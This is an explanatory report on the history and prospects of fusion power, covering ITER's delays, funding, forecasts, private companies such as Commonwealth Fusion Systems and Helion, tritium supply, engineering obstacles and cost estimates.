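ITER was supposed to settle whether fusion by magnetic confinement could work. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed an international machine at their 1985 summit. The first full design, finished in 1998, was so expensive that the United States withdrew for several years and the other partners had the machine redesigned at about half the cost. In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in southern France. ITER is meant to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of ten, for several minutes. It will generate no electricity, so it is an experiment rather than a demonstration plant.

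| Schedule | First plasma or start of research | Deuterium-tritium operation | Approximate construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | Early 2020s | €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €25 billion |

The costs are approximate because the partners mostly contribute parts instead of money, and each accounts for its parts in its own way. The 2025 start date was for a brief, cool plasma in a half-equipped ITER vessel, whereas the 2034 date is for a more complete one. Even so, in both 2006 and 2024, first operation was scheduled for ten years later.

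Little of this delay came from plasma physics. Seven partners wanted their own industries to learn to make the difficult parts, so factories on three continents built pieces that had to fit within millimetres. In 2022 engineers found that the edges of some vacuum vessel sections did not match well enough to weld, and that pipes on the heat shields had cracked from corrosion. Workers had to remove a section they had already installed. The pandemic and a halt by the French nuclear regulator added to the delay.

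Assembly has gone much better since. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth of nine vessel modules went in almost six months early. In late November crews lowered the seventh, about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear, between two neighbours with five centimetres to spare on each side. The project is now six months ahead of the 2024 schedule and expects to place the last two modules by mid-2027, according to 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report. Crews will then weld the ring shut. The six-month gain is encouraging after two decades of slippage, but small for a programme still 13 years from full operation.

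ITER's delays also delay the plants that governments meant to base on it. *Re-examining the Role of Nuclear Fusion in a Renewables-Based Energy Mix* (Nicholas, Davis and colleagues, 2021) concluded that a commercial plant could not come before 2055, based on ITER's 2035 date and a European plan for a demonstration plant about 20 years later. ITER's date is now 2039, which moves the result of the same calculation to 2059.

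Rafelski and Steinmetz go further and argue that ITER has held fusion back by taking money and talent that newer ideas needed. They favour laser methods and fuels that give off few neutrons, and Rafelski holds patents in the area. Their complaint has some merit, because the large tokamaks of the 1980s had no successor of ITER's type for 40 years while researchers waited for ITER. But the fuels they prefer are further from breakeven than anything ITER will try.

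### Is fusion late only because governments underfunded it?

Many fusion researchers say that inadequate funding held fusion back. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded the fusion company Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that it had crippled the technology, and that experienced colleagues left when money was short and often did not come back. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* makes the strongest claim, that fusion would probably have begun to transform energy by 2000 if it had received at least $30 billion a year from 1980.

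The gap between plan and budget was large. The table below compares two of the 1976 paths with what Congress provided for magnetic fusion, in millions of 1978 dollars. The figures for actual funding are approximate.

| Year | Path II (plant in 2005) | Path III (plant in 1998) | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 330 |
| 1984 | 413 | 648 | 290 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 160 |
| 1996 | 571 | 852 | 100 |

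From 1978 to 1998 the United States spent a little over a quarter of what the reference path required. The planners had said that a level research budget might never produce a plant, and the actual budget fell. In February 1986 Livermore finished a $372 million magnetic mirror machine, and the government shut it down before the first experiment. It would be unfair to count the 1998 target as a failed forecast in the same sense as Cockcroft's.

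It is much less clear that the money would have bought a power plant, partly because the plan's cost estimates were far too low. The plan allowed $400 million for the ignition machine, $800 million for the experimental reactor and $1.2 billion for the demonstration plant, a total of about $12 billion in today's money. That is roughly half the cost of ITER, which does only the ignition machine's job. International management has made ITER more expensive than it had to be, but probably not by enough to account for the difference.

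The physics also turned out worse than the planners hoped. They were extrapolating from small tokamaks heated mainly by the current in the plasma. When researchers added powerful beams in the late 1970s and early 1980s, they found that extra heating makes a plasma lose heat faster. The confinement time falls roughly as the square root of the power, so quadrupling the heating only doubles the heat the plasma holds. In 1982 a German team found by accident that under some conditions the plasma's edge forms a barrier and confinement roughly doubles. ITER's design relies on this effect, which no theory had predicted. More money would have brought more experiments and perhaps an earlier discovery, but the machine due to begin construction in 1979 would have come too soon to use it. The fast-pulsed devices in the plan's third line performed so badly that Los Alamos closed the main one within about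 two years.

Fusion programmes have made little progress on other problems. A plant has to make its own tritium to replace what it burns, and no one has yet run a system that does this. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, which can make another from lithium. Some neutrons always miss the lithium, and some tritium decays or gets stuck in the walls, so a plant has to multiply its neutrons and catch nearly all of them while also collecting their heat. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a plant delivering 1,000 MW would burn 160 kg of tritium a year. JET's licensed store was 90 grams, which such a plant would use in about five hours.

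The walls are even harder to plan for. Fusion neutrons carry several times the energy of typical fission neutrons, and they add to the damage by creating helium inside the metal. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory in California told Gizmodo that materials are the biggest obstacle. In the 1980s, researchers began designing steels that would be only low-level waste a century after use. Nicholas and colleagues report that, by recent calculations, the leading European steel will miss that standard.

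Little is known about how neutrons would affect a fusion plant's walls, partly because governments saved money on testing. The 1976 plan included a $500 million reactor for testing materials and components, which the United States never built, and no country has yet finished a facility that exposes materials to neutrons as a fusion plant would. But irradiating steel for the equivalent of ten years in a plant takes several years at best, and if the steel fails, the designers have to start again. A larger budget can pay for more tests at once, but it can't make each test much shorter.

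The United States also accounted for only about a third of the world fusion effort in 1976, by ERDA's estimate. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union ran large programmes under different politics, and they stopped at the same point. None of them had the money for the next machine, so a lack of funding may still explain why they stopped, but one country's budget cuts are a poor explanation.

The best test of whether more money would have kept fusion on schedule is the projects that were funded, and they ran late too. NIF received $3.5 billion, plus several hundred million dollars a year to run, and still reached ignition more than a decade late. ITER's partners have kept paying while its first plasma has slipped by 18 years. The breeder reactor is a similar case in fission. Its American budget in 1976 was nearly three times that of magnetic fusion, but it never produced a commercial plant. Full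 funding would probably have produced a burning tokamak plasma by the 2000s, and perhaps a little net electricity. A demonstration plant in 1998 would have needed good luck with all of confinement, tritium and steel, and even that plant would not have had to be profitable.

### Counting the years until fusion

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023), Takeda, Keeley and Managi tried to test the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. They searched three publication databases for phrases such as "years away" and found 45 works from 1985 to 2022 that estimated how many years remained. They sorted the estimates by hand into forecasts of a demonstration plant and forecasts of a commercial one, took the midpoint of any range, and fitted both a straight line and a curve to each group.

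On the curves, expectations worsened until the 2000s and then improved. The wait for a commercial plant peaked at 53 years in 2001 and that for a demonstration plant at 29 years in 2006. Takeda and colleagues summarize the demonstration forecasts at ten-year intervals, and adding each wait to its year gives the date that researchers in effect expected:

| Year | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
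| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

If this is right, the expected date slipped by nearly 30 years over two decades, then stayed the same for the next decade, as it should when progress is on schedule.

The evidence is too weak to rely on, however. At least a dozen of the entries are versions of the joke. One comes from a book written "to dispel the notion" that fusion is always 50 years away, yet it is counted as a 50-year forecast. Takeda and colleagues defend this by saying that authors choose quotations that match their own mood, but a joke repeated in 2009 is weak evidence of what its teller expected. Another entry counts ITER's first burning plasma as a demonstration plant, though ITER will not make electricity. The straight lines show the wait shrinking by only three to five months a year, when it should shrink by twelve, and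 with so few points neither trend is statistically distinguishable from no change. Takeda is a co-founder of a fusion engineering company.

Rafelski and Steinmetz plotted forecasts from 1986 to 2025, many of them from the same list, and concluded the opposite, that a conventional magnetic reactor will not arrive in the foreseeable future. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), Peter Turchi, who has worked on fusion for 60 years, offers a rule of thumb from briefings he attended: when the programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away, when they were 20, it was 20 years away, and so on.

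Official American targets form a more consistent series, because each came from people who ran or advised a programme. The 1976 reference plan set a target of 22 years for a demonstration plant, and the 1980 Act set one of 20 years. By the early 1990s the target was over 30 years away. In 2021 a National Academies panel called for a pilot plant to be running by 2040, 19 years later. That is about as long as the wait planned in 1976, when no tokamak had yet produced a megawatt of fusion power.

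## 2021–2026: Private fusion companies and their target dates

More than 50 private companies now work on fusion, about twice as many as five years ago, and several have set dates for selling electricity. The best-funded, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), aims for the early 2030s. Helion Energy, which promised power to Microsoft from 2028, now expects full output by the end of 2030. By autumn 2026, CFS and Helion had already contracted to sell electricity from their first plants, but no company had reported scientific breakeven.

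### Stronger magnets, better simulation and private money

The main technical change is in the magnets. ITER's superconductors stop working in fields much above 13 tesla. High-temperature superconductors, which come as thin coated tape, can carry large currents at 20 tesla or more, although CFS still has to cool them to about −250 °C.

A stronger field allows a much smaller machine. A magnetic field's pressure rises with the square of its strength, and a tokamak can hold plasma at a few percent of that pressure. At a given temperature, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the plasma pressure, and therefore with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives 16 times as much power. CFS's test machine, SPARC, has a field of 12.2 tesla in the plasma, compared with ITER's 5.3, so in theory it could produce 28 times the power per cubic metre. CFS plans to use only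 part of this advantage, because a plasma is more stable when its pressure is low relative to the field.

Simulation has also improved. Designers used to estimate how well a new tokamak would hold heat by fitting a formula to the results of older ones. Supercomputers can now calculate much of the turbulence that carries heat out of the plasma. *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (2026) describes CFS's planned power plant, ARC, as one of the first designed from the start with such calculations.

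Private investors now spend far more on fusion than the US government does. The Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade body, counted $4.48 billion of new funding in the year to July 2026, more than five times the yearly federal fusion budget. The data firm PitchBook, which counts differently, recorded $3.3 billion in all of 2025 and $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). CFS alone has raised $4 billion, which it estimates is about 30% of all the money the industry has raised (World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026)).

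The companies also have customers in the owners of artificial intelligence data centres, who need large amounts of electricity day and night and are willing to sign contracts for plants that do not exist yet. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that the situation was unlike that of any other energy technology.

### Commonwealth Fusion Systems: SPARC and ARC

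CFS spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018 and hoped to have a pilot plant working within 15 years, by 2033. It planned to start SPARC in 2025, but a later conference summary, *Overview of Preparation for SPARC Q>1 and Retiring Physics Risks For ARC* (Hillesheim), gave 2026 for the first plasma. In late August 2026 the company still expected to start "in coming months", according to its blog post *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). The first plasma will be a low-power trial, so SPARC is unlikely to reach breakeven before 2027. CFS still plans ARC for the early 2030s, which leaves it less time to learn from SPARC than it originally planned.

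So far CFS has mainly tested magnets. A large prototype coil reached 20 tesla in 2021, and a second type, whose field has to change quickly, worked in 2024. By August 2026 the company had tested 13 of SPARC's 18 main magnets, and they performed almost identically. These tests were real progress on the part of the early design that had most worried outside reviewers.

SPARC's gain is still a prediction, though a fairly safe one. CFS designed the machine for a gain above 10, so it could fall well short and still pass breakeven, and tokamaks have a longer experimental record than any other fusion device. If SPARC succeeds, it will be the first magnetic machine to pass breakeven, as Livermore's laser did in 2022, but it has no equipment for generating electricity.

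ARC is meant to go straight to the third step, a demonstration plant. CFS plans to build it in Chesterfield County, Virginia, and sell half of its 400 MW to Google. The Italian energy company Eni has also agreed to buy power. In June 2026 CFS and its partners published five papers on the plant's physics, with 58 co-authors, two-thirds of them from outside the company. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant* summarizes the design:

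| | SPARC | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Major radius (centre of the ring to middle of the plasma) | 1.85 m | 4.6 m |
| Magnetic field in the plasma | 12.2 tesla | 11.4 tesla |
| Plasma current | 8.7 million amperes | 12 million amperes |
| Fusion power | About 140 MW | About 1,100 MW |
| Length of a pulse at full power | About 10 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Net electricity | None | 400 MW |

The first version of ARC, described by Sorbom, Ball and colleagues in *ARC* (2015), would have produced 200 to 250 MW of electricity from a machine with a radius of 3.3 metres. The current version would be 40% wider and produce nearly twice as much electricity.

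ARC's fusion power is also uncertain. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026) gives a range of about 900 to 1,300 MW from different models, with the more detailed models generally towards the lower end. A shortfall would reduce the electricity left to sell by a larger percentage than the fall in fusion power, because the plant's own consumption would stay about the same. Suppose ARC generates 500 MW of electricity at its design power and uses 100 MW itself, leaving 400 MW to sell. If fusion power fell by 18%, to 900 MW, the plant would generate about 409 MW and have about 309 MW to sell, 23% less than planned.

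The larger uncertainty is how a plasma behaves when it mostly heats itself. Helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so at a gain of *Q*, the share of heating that comes from fusion is *Q*/(*Q* + 5). That share was about 6% in JET's last record run and would be about two-thirds in SPARC at a gain of 10. In ARC, helium would supply about 220 MW and external systems 21.5 MW, so fusion would provide 91% of the heating and the operators would directly control less than a tenth.

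*Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) raises this objection to both ARC and a similar British design. Both designs draw on decades of tokamak experiments, but none of those plasmas ignited, and the paper warns against trusting large extrapolations over basic physics. It also discusses which questions about control CFS should answer with SPARC before settling ARC's design.

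CFS agrees that it needs SPARC for this. In Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Four CFS physicists answer your burning questions about our ARC power plant*, physicist Jon Hillesheim lists what the company wants to learn, including how sudden losses of the plasma scale with current, how to remove heat at high power, and how large ARC has to be. CFS plans to leave the parts nearest the plasma until last so that it can still change them. A Department of Energy panel of 14 outside experts has also reviewed ARC's early design (Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*). But if SPARC showed that ARC had to be larger, CFS would also need to change the magnets and the building, which it could hardly do late in construction.

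### Helion: electricity by 2028

Helion, based near Seattle, builds machines that form a ring of plasma at each end of a long tube, fire the rings at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour, and squeeze the merged plasma with magnets. As the plasma expands, it pushes back against the magnetic field and drives current in the surrounding coils. Helion would collect this electricity without a steam turbine.

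Direct energy recovery could greatly reduce the amount of fusion the machine needs. Helion's seventh prototype, Polaris, can store 50 MJ for each pulse. If the coils recovered 95% of it, as the company hopes, fusion would have to supply the remaining 2.5 MJ. At 85% recovery, that would rise to 7.5 MJ. Carter, who is independent of the company, calls direct recovery a real advantage if it works.

Deuterium-tritium fuel makes this harder because neutrons carry away four-fifths of the fusion energy, and the coils cannot collect it. To gain 2.5 MJ from the coils, Polaris would need to release at least 12.5 MJ of fusion energy per pulse, while Livermore's laser has achieved at most 8.6 MJ. Helion therefore wants its plants to run on deuterium and helium-3, although this fuel must be heated to about 200 million °C.

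Helion's dates have moved several times. In 2021 it said that Polaris might produce net electricity as soon as 2024. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with at least 50 MW from 2028, with financial penalties if it fails. Its plant, Orion, is now under construction in Malaga, Washington. In September 2026, Neuhauser (2026) reported in the Axios article *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion had removed from its website the forecast that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. On that page, Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year and does not define the term.

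Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that the company would "in no universe" have 50 MW in full operation in 2028. She said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year, which might not mean supplying any power. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) reported in November that Helion now aims for full power by the end of 2030.

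The goal for Polaris has also become easier. Helion used to promise net electricity, or engineering breakeven, and now promises to demonstrate "electricity from fusion". The company says the industry had never defined net electricity well. The new goal is only first electricity, the second step on the ladder, and a machine that recovered only a trace of fusion energy could meet it.

Helion (2026) announced in February that Polaris had become the first private machine to fuse deuterium and tritium, and that it had reached 150 million °C. These results are useful, but temperature is only one part of the Lawson condition. Helion publishes little peer-reviewed data, and no published result shows net electricity.

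Helion is also still working on basic questions. GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* describes a machine less than an eighth the size of Polaris that the company is building to study how the plasma rings form and merge. A small, quick testbed is sensible engineering, but Helion was already putting up the walls of the Orion power plant. It planned to start the testbed by the end of summer 2026, which left about two years to use the results in Orion.

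John Slough, the physicist whose research led to Helion, has since split with the company. In Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, he argues that such violent collisions destabilize the plasma, so it loses the magnetic field holding it together before enough fusion can occur. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, replies that Slough relies on outdated one-dimensional models and that the pulse ends before many instabilities can grow.

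Karl Lackner, of Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, disputes another assumption on which Helion's case depends, that it can keep the fuel nuclei much hotter than the electrons around them. Both contribute to the pressure, but only the nuclei fuse. If the electrons in a hydrogen plasma stayed at a tenth of the nuclei's temperature, the same magnetic field could hold 1.8 times as much fuel as at equal temperatures, and the fusion rate would be 3.3 times higher. Lackner's group calculates that collisions would heat the electrons too quickly for the temperature difference to be easy to maintain. Helion answers that the difference has to last only as long as the pulse.

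The French physicist Timothée Nicolas, who describes himself as pessimistic about all fusion companies, concludes that a machine like Helion's Polaris would probably not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Axios that Helion's assumptions seemed wrong "by orders of magnitude". Helion replies that it can recover energy much more efficiently than older experiments did.

Helion could settle much of this by publishing how much fusion energy each pulse releases, how long the plasma lasts and how much of the stored energy the coils recover. Until it does, outsiders have little reason to prefer its models to those of its critics. Investors still put in $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and the round had grown to $500 million by September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*).

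### Pacific Fusion and Zap Energy

Pacific Fusion, founded in 2023, has commitments of more than $900 million, which its investors release as it meets technical goals. It plans to send an enormous electric current through a small metal cylinder of fuel for about a ten-millionth of a second, so that the current's magnetic field crushes the cylinder. Its target for 2030 is to release more fusion energy than the whole machine stores before a shot. This target is much stricter than scientific breakeven because it counts the energy lost on the way to the fuel. The company broke ground on a test facility in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 2026.

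The method builds on the MagLIF experiments at Sandia National Laboratories. With deuterium-tritium fuel, the best of those shots would have released about 2,000 joules, from a machine that stores around 20 million. Pacific Fusion therefore has to raise the ratio of energy released to energy stored by a factor of about 10,000. In its simulations the energy released rises steeply with the current, as it did in smaller experiments, but no one has tested this kind of target at the current the company plans to use. The company set its target date too recently for it to have slipped.

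Zap Energy, another Seattle-area company, also uses a current to squeeze plasma, but in a device without large magnets. A column of plasma squeezed this way normally kinks and breaks up, as British and American researchers learned in the 1950s. Zap makes different layers of the plasma flow at different speeds, which slows the kinking. In 2022 it started a machine designed to reach breakeven, but it has not reported reaching it. It recently decided to develop fission reactors as well, to earn revenue sooner and as a hedge (GeekWire), though its president, Benj Conway, says this "isn't a pivot".

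| Company | Original date | Date or status in late 2026 | Measured | Still only modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | SPARC running in 2025; pilot plant by 2033 | SPARC due to start within months; ARC in the early 2030s | Magnet performance | Gain in SPARC; everything about ARC's plasma |
| Helion | Net electricity in 2024; 50 MW plant in 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028; full power by the end of 2030 | Deuterium-tritium fusion; 150 million °C | Net electricity; use of helium-3 |
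| Pacific Fusion | More energy out than the machine stores by 2030 | Building its test facility | Related experiments at Sandia | Gain at full current |
| Zap Energy | Breakeven in a machine started in 2022 | Not reported; now also developing fission | Fusion in short pulses | Breakeven |

### Selling power before a machine has made any

None of the four companies has completed the first step, if that means releasing more energy than the fuel receives, as Fermi's reactor and Livermore's laser did, although two have already agreed to sell electricity from the third step.

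Fission companies sold their plants at a later stage of the technology's development than fusion companies have. When General Electric agreed in 1955 to build Dresden 1, reactors had been running for over 12 years and had already made electricity. By the Oyster Creek sale in 1963, Dresden and Yankee Rowe had been supplying customers for three years. Buyers could be confident that a reactor would work, although they were badly wrong about the cost. Microsoft and Google cannot yet be confident that a fusion plant will work or about what it will cost.

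The jump in power is also larger for fusion than it was for fission. The reactors American utilities ordered in 1967 were about four times as powerful as the largest one with a real operating record. ARC would release eight times as much fusion power as SPARC, which has no operating record, in pulses some 90 times as long.

A customer that agrees to buy electricity normally pays only when it arrives, so the developer and its investors bear the cost of delay, much as General Electric did under its turnkey contracts. Microsoft therefore risks little beyond having to find 50 MW elsewhere, and its agreement to buy power is weak evidence that Helion's Orion plant will work. Some customers also have other interests in the fusion companies. Google has invested in CFS, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has backed Helion, left Helion's board as OpenAI and Helion explored a partnership.

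Early contracts help with tasks that take years regardless of the physics, such as obtaining a site, a grid connection and a licence. CFS has already applied to connect ARC to the regional grid. Licensing should be easier than for fission because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than reactors. Washington State's health department issued Helion's two licences for Orion, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026). A fusion plant cannot have a runaway chain reaction and has far less decay heat than a fission reactor, so the lighter rules are reasonable. They should spare fusion builders some of the redesign that made American fission plants so expensive.

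### Tritium

Even if SPARC achieved a gain of 10, several engineering problems would remain, and tritium supply probably leaves the least room for error. At 1,100 MW of fusion power and a capacity factor of 90%, ARC would burn about 55 kg of tritium a year. The world's civilian stock, mostly from Canadian fission reactors, is only about 25 to 30 kg, which ARC would use up in about six months.

The plant therefore has to make its own tritium. ARC would sit in a tank of molten salt containing lithium, which would absorb the neutrons, produce tritium and carry away the heat. If it produced 5% less tritium than it burned, CFS would have to buy nearly 3 kg a year. At $30,000 a gram, a commonly quoted price, this would cost about $83 million a year, or $26 for each MWh the plant sold. Canadian reactors could not supply enough tritium for many such plants, whatever the price.

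SPARC will not test tritium breeding, because it has no equipment for it. CFS plans separate research on it. A scientist named Hamner told The Debrief that the ARC papers neither detail the tritium process nor demonstrate that it works, and that a working plant still needs "many engineering person-years". A CFS spokesperson agreed that the company had to build on the papers, but said it would be able to produce tritium for its own operations and for future plants.

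Helion's preferred fuel, deuterium and helium-3, also has a supply problem, because helium-3 is extremely scarce. It forms when tritium decays, at a rate of about 5.6% of the stock each year. Producing 50 MW of fusion power from this fuel would use about 2.7 kg of helium-3 a year. Getting it all from decay would take about 48 kg of tritium, more than the world has. Fusing deuterium with itself also makes helium-3 directly, so Helion would need a smaller store of tritium, but that reaction gives off neutrons and is harder to produce.

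### Heat, neutrons and time out of service

A compact machine has less wall to absorb its heat. Excluding the energy carried by neutrons, ARC's plasma would give off about 240 MW, compared with 150 MW in ITER, which is a third wider. Much of this heat follows the magnetic field to small areas at the top and bottom of the vessel, called divertors. CFS plans to add a little neon or argon there, which would glow and spread the heat over a larger surface before the plasma touches the divertor. Existing tokamaks do this at lower power. SPARC has the same type of divertor and should test this method well, though only for seconds at a time.

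A tokamak can also lose its plasma within milliseconds, an event called a disruption. The heat can melt the wall's surface, and the collapsing current puts large forces on the metal. The design target in *ARC disruption physics and strategy* (Sweeney, Riccardo and colleagues, 2026) is to survive one disruption a day, if operators inject gas in time to soften it, and to restart within tens of seconds. ARC would run about 90 pulses a day, so roughly one pulse in 90 could end in a disruption. Disruptions without the gas "must be rare", and Sweeney and colleagues say that SPARC will have to show how rare. They predict that the loads in ARC will be within a factor of two of those in SPARC, so SPARC is a useful test here too.

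SPARC will be much less useful for studying neutron damage because it will run too briefly to expose its walls to anything like the dose in a power plant. CFS plans to replace ARC's vacuum vessel regularly instead of waiting for a metal that lasts for decades. In the 2015 design, the magnets came apart so that crews could lift out the old vessel. Regular replacement avoids a slow research programme but makes the plant's income depend on how quickly robots can replace a large, radioactive vessel. If a vessel lasts two years and the replacement takes three months, the plant is available 89% of the time. If the replacement takes nine months, availability falls to 73%, and the construction cost per unit of electricity rises by more than a fifth.

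Unplanned failures would add to this. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, warns that a fault inside the plasma chamber could shut a plant down for months. Fission operators struggled for decades to keep their plants running, although they could reach most of their equipment without opening the reactor.

Pulsed fusion machines have to repeat their pulses reliably. Helion says its new switches can survive hundreds of millions of pulses. They would need to, because a plant firing ten times a second would complete 100 million in under four months. Pacific Fusion's machine would fire less often but release more energy each time. The company's test facility is for single shots, but a plant releasing 1,000 MJ per shot would have to fire every second to produce 1,000 MW of heat, with a new target in place each time.

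Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within the next decade, but perhaps only in bursts of 20 seconds or less, too short for the power to be sold. CFS designed ARC's 15-minute pulses to address this problem, with heat in the salt keeping the turbine running during the one-minute pauses. CFS has not yet shown that it can repeat these pulses about 33,000 times a year.

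Carter says the industry has not seriously addressed several of these problems and hopes the national laboratories will. That is a reasonable division of labour, since every company needs the same materials data and fuel technology, but it means private timetables depend partly on public budgets.

### National roadmaps

Governments have also set new dates:

| Country | Plan | Target |
|---|---|---|
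| United States | Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap, October 2025 | Public research and test facilities to support private plants by the mid-2030s |
| Britain | STEP, a prototype plant on the site of a former coal plant in Nottinghamshire, with £2.5 billion over five years | 2040 |
| Japan | Revised national strategy, June 2025 | Demonstrate fusion electricity in the 2030s |
| China | BEST, a tokamak under construction in Hefei | Complete it in 2027 and generate some electricity around 2030 |
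| Germany | Action plan, October 2025, with about €2 billion by 2029 | A fusion plant in Germany, with no fixed date |

The American roadmap covers the right problems, including materials, tritium and the blanket of lithium around the plasma. It leaves the power plants to private companies, which the 1976 plan did not. It sets goals but, like the 1980 Act, does not fund them. In April 2026 the Department of Energy announced $135 million for the hardest technical barriers, which Scientific American called the department's largest fusion investment to date. That is about 3% of what private investors provided in a year, and most of their money goes to the companies' own machines.

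The companies want more public help. Kirtley told Heatmap News that Helion's first priority in Congress was to extend and expand a tax credit for clean manufacturing. The credit will start to phase out in 2030, the year Orion is now due to reach full power. A plant that relied on such a credit would still be a demonstration plant, even if it had a paying customer.

Independent experts mostly expect a pilot plant later than the companies do. Carter thinks one is feasible in the 2030s. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, and thinks a commercial reactor is more likely around the middle of the century.

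## What fusion electricity may cost and how fast it could spread

Published studies estimate that power from about the tenth fusion plant would cost $110 to $144 per MWh in 2018 prices. Reaching that cost would generally require construction costs to fall by about 20% each time the number of plants doubles, a rate no country has achieved with fission. If a first plant started running in 2033 and the industry then expanded as fast as wind and solar power have, fusion would reach 1% of the world's energy supply in the late 2050s.

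### The published estimates

Böhnlein and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin took 590 cost and performance figures from their 56 sources, dated 1975 to 2024. They converted the costs to 2018 dollars and grouped the figures by machine type and stage of development. For each group with enough data, they fitted a probability curve to the construction cost estimates, drew 10,000 values from it and calculated a levelized cost for each value, assuming financing at 7% a year.

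| Type and stage | Overnight cost estimates ($/kW) | Central levelized cost ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic, first plant | 6,133–29,131 | 207 |
| Magnetic, later plant, number not stated | 2,519–15,856 | 121 |
| Magnetic, tenth plant | 3,161–13,440 | 115 |
| Inertial, tenth plant | 1,718–9,122 | 110 |
| Magneto-inertial, tenth plant | 4,889–13,427 | 144 |

Magneto-inertial machines, such as Helion's, combine magnetic fields with rapid compression. American prices have risen about 30% since 2018, so $115 then is about $150 now. The Berlin team thinks power from a tenth plant would cost about as much as power from today's fission reactors, and that those reactors already cannot compete with renewables and batteries.

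The simulation turns a range of opinions into a range of costs, so it cannot correct an error that most of the estimates share. Böhnlein and colleagues warn that optimistic experts probably shaped the figures, and they expect the first real plants to cost much more. They also want governments to concentrate on renewables, so they are not neutral, but some of the assumptions they collected do look generous. The typical source assumes a capacity factor of 75% even for the first magnetic plant. *The Role of Fusion Energy in a Decarbonized Electricity System* (Armstrong, Field and colleagues, 2024), an MIT study that the energy company Eni funded, assumes 40% for early plants, rising to 85% over 25 years. Capital for the average first plant in the Berlin data costs about $199 per MWh at a capacity factor of 75% and $373 at 40%.

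A few of the estimates are too high, because the highest first-plant costs are for ITER and a planned Chinese test reactor, which are experiments and not designs for cheap power stations. The cost ranking of the three types of plant is also doubtful. Magneto-inertial plants are the most expensive in the Berlin results, but that result rests on only two estimates of construction cost. The MIT team, working from lists of parts and materials, found magneto-inertial plants generally cheaper to build than magnetic ones, but cautioned that they were much further from scientific breakeven.

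### How quickly costs might fall

The average first magnetic plant in the Berlin data costs $12,592 per kilowatt and the average tenth plant $6,086. Going from one plant to ten takes 3.32 doublings, so the learning rate that connects the two averages is

1 − (6,086/12,592)^(1/3.32) = 19.7%

Böhnlein and colleagues randomly paired first-plant and tenth-plant costs for magnetic fusion 10,000 times and got an average learning rate of 19.5%. Their rates are higher for magneto-inertial machines (20.7%) and inertial ones (30%). But they found no first-plant estimates for either type in the literature, so they took the magnetic figures and added 50% for magneto-inertial machines and 30% for inertial ones, because both are less mature. A higher starting cost makes the fall to the tenth plant steeper, so these two rates partly reflect the team's own assumption.

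In a 2026 paper in Nature Energy, Tang, Noll, Panda and Schmidt of ETH Zurich examined whether 20% is plausible. Earlier projections had used rates of 8% to 20%, which they call highly arbitrary. Fusion has no cost record from which to calculate a rate, so they looked for characteristics that predict how quickly other technologies become cheaper, and used interviews with experts to assess how fusion compares.

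Tang and colleagues estimated fusion's learning rate from three characteristics of the plants, which were unit size, complexity and need for customization. Large units slow learning because manufacturers build fewer of them for the same capacity, which gives them fewer chances to improve the product. A single 400 MW plant has the capacity of a million 400-watt solar panels. Complexity slows learning because changing one part of a machine can force engineers to redesign others. Customization slows it because builders who adapt each plant to its site and local rules repeat less of their earlier work. The team judged fusion plants to be very large and extraordinarily complex, with an intermediate need for customization. Existing technologies with these characteristics have learning rates of 2% to 8%, so the team proposed that range for both magnetic and laser fusion.

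The table applies three rates to the average first plant in the Berlin data. The last column uses the Berlin assumptions for a tenth magnetic plant, including six years of construction, a 30-year life and about $30 per MWh for operation, maintenance and fuel.

| Learning rate | Tenth plant ($/kW) | Hundredth plant ($/kW) | Power from the hundredth plant ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11,800 | 11,000 | 194 |
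| 8% | 9,500 | 7,200 | 138 |
| 20% | 6,000 | 2,900 | 73 |

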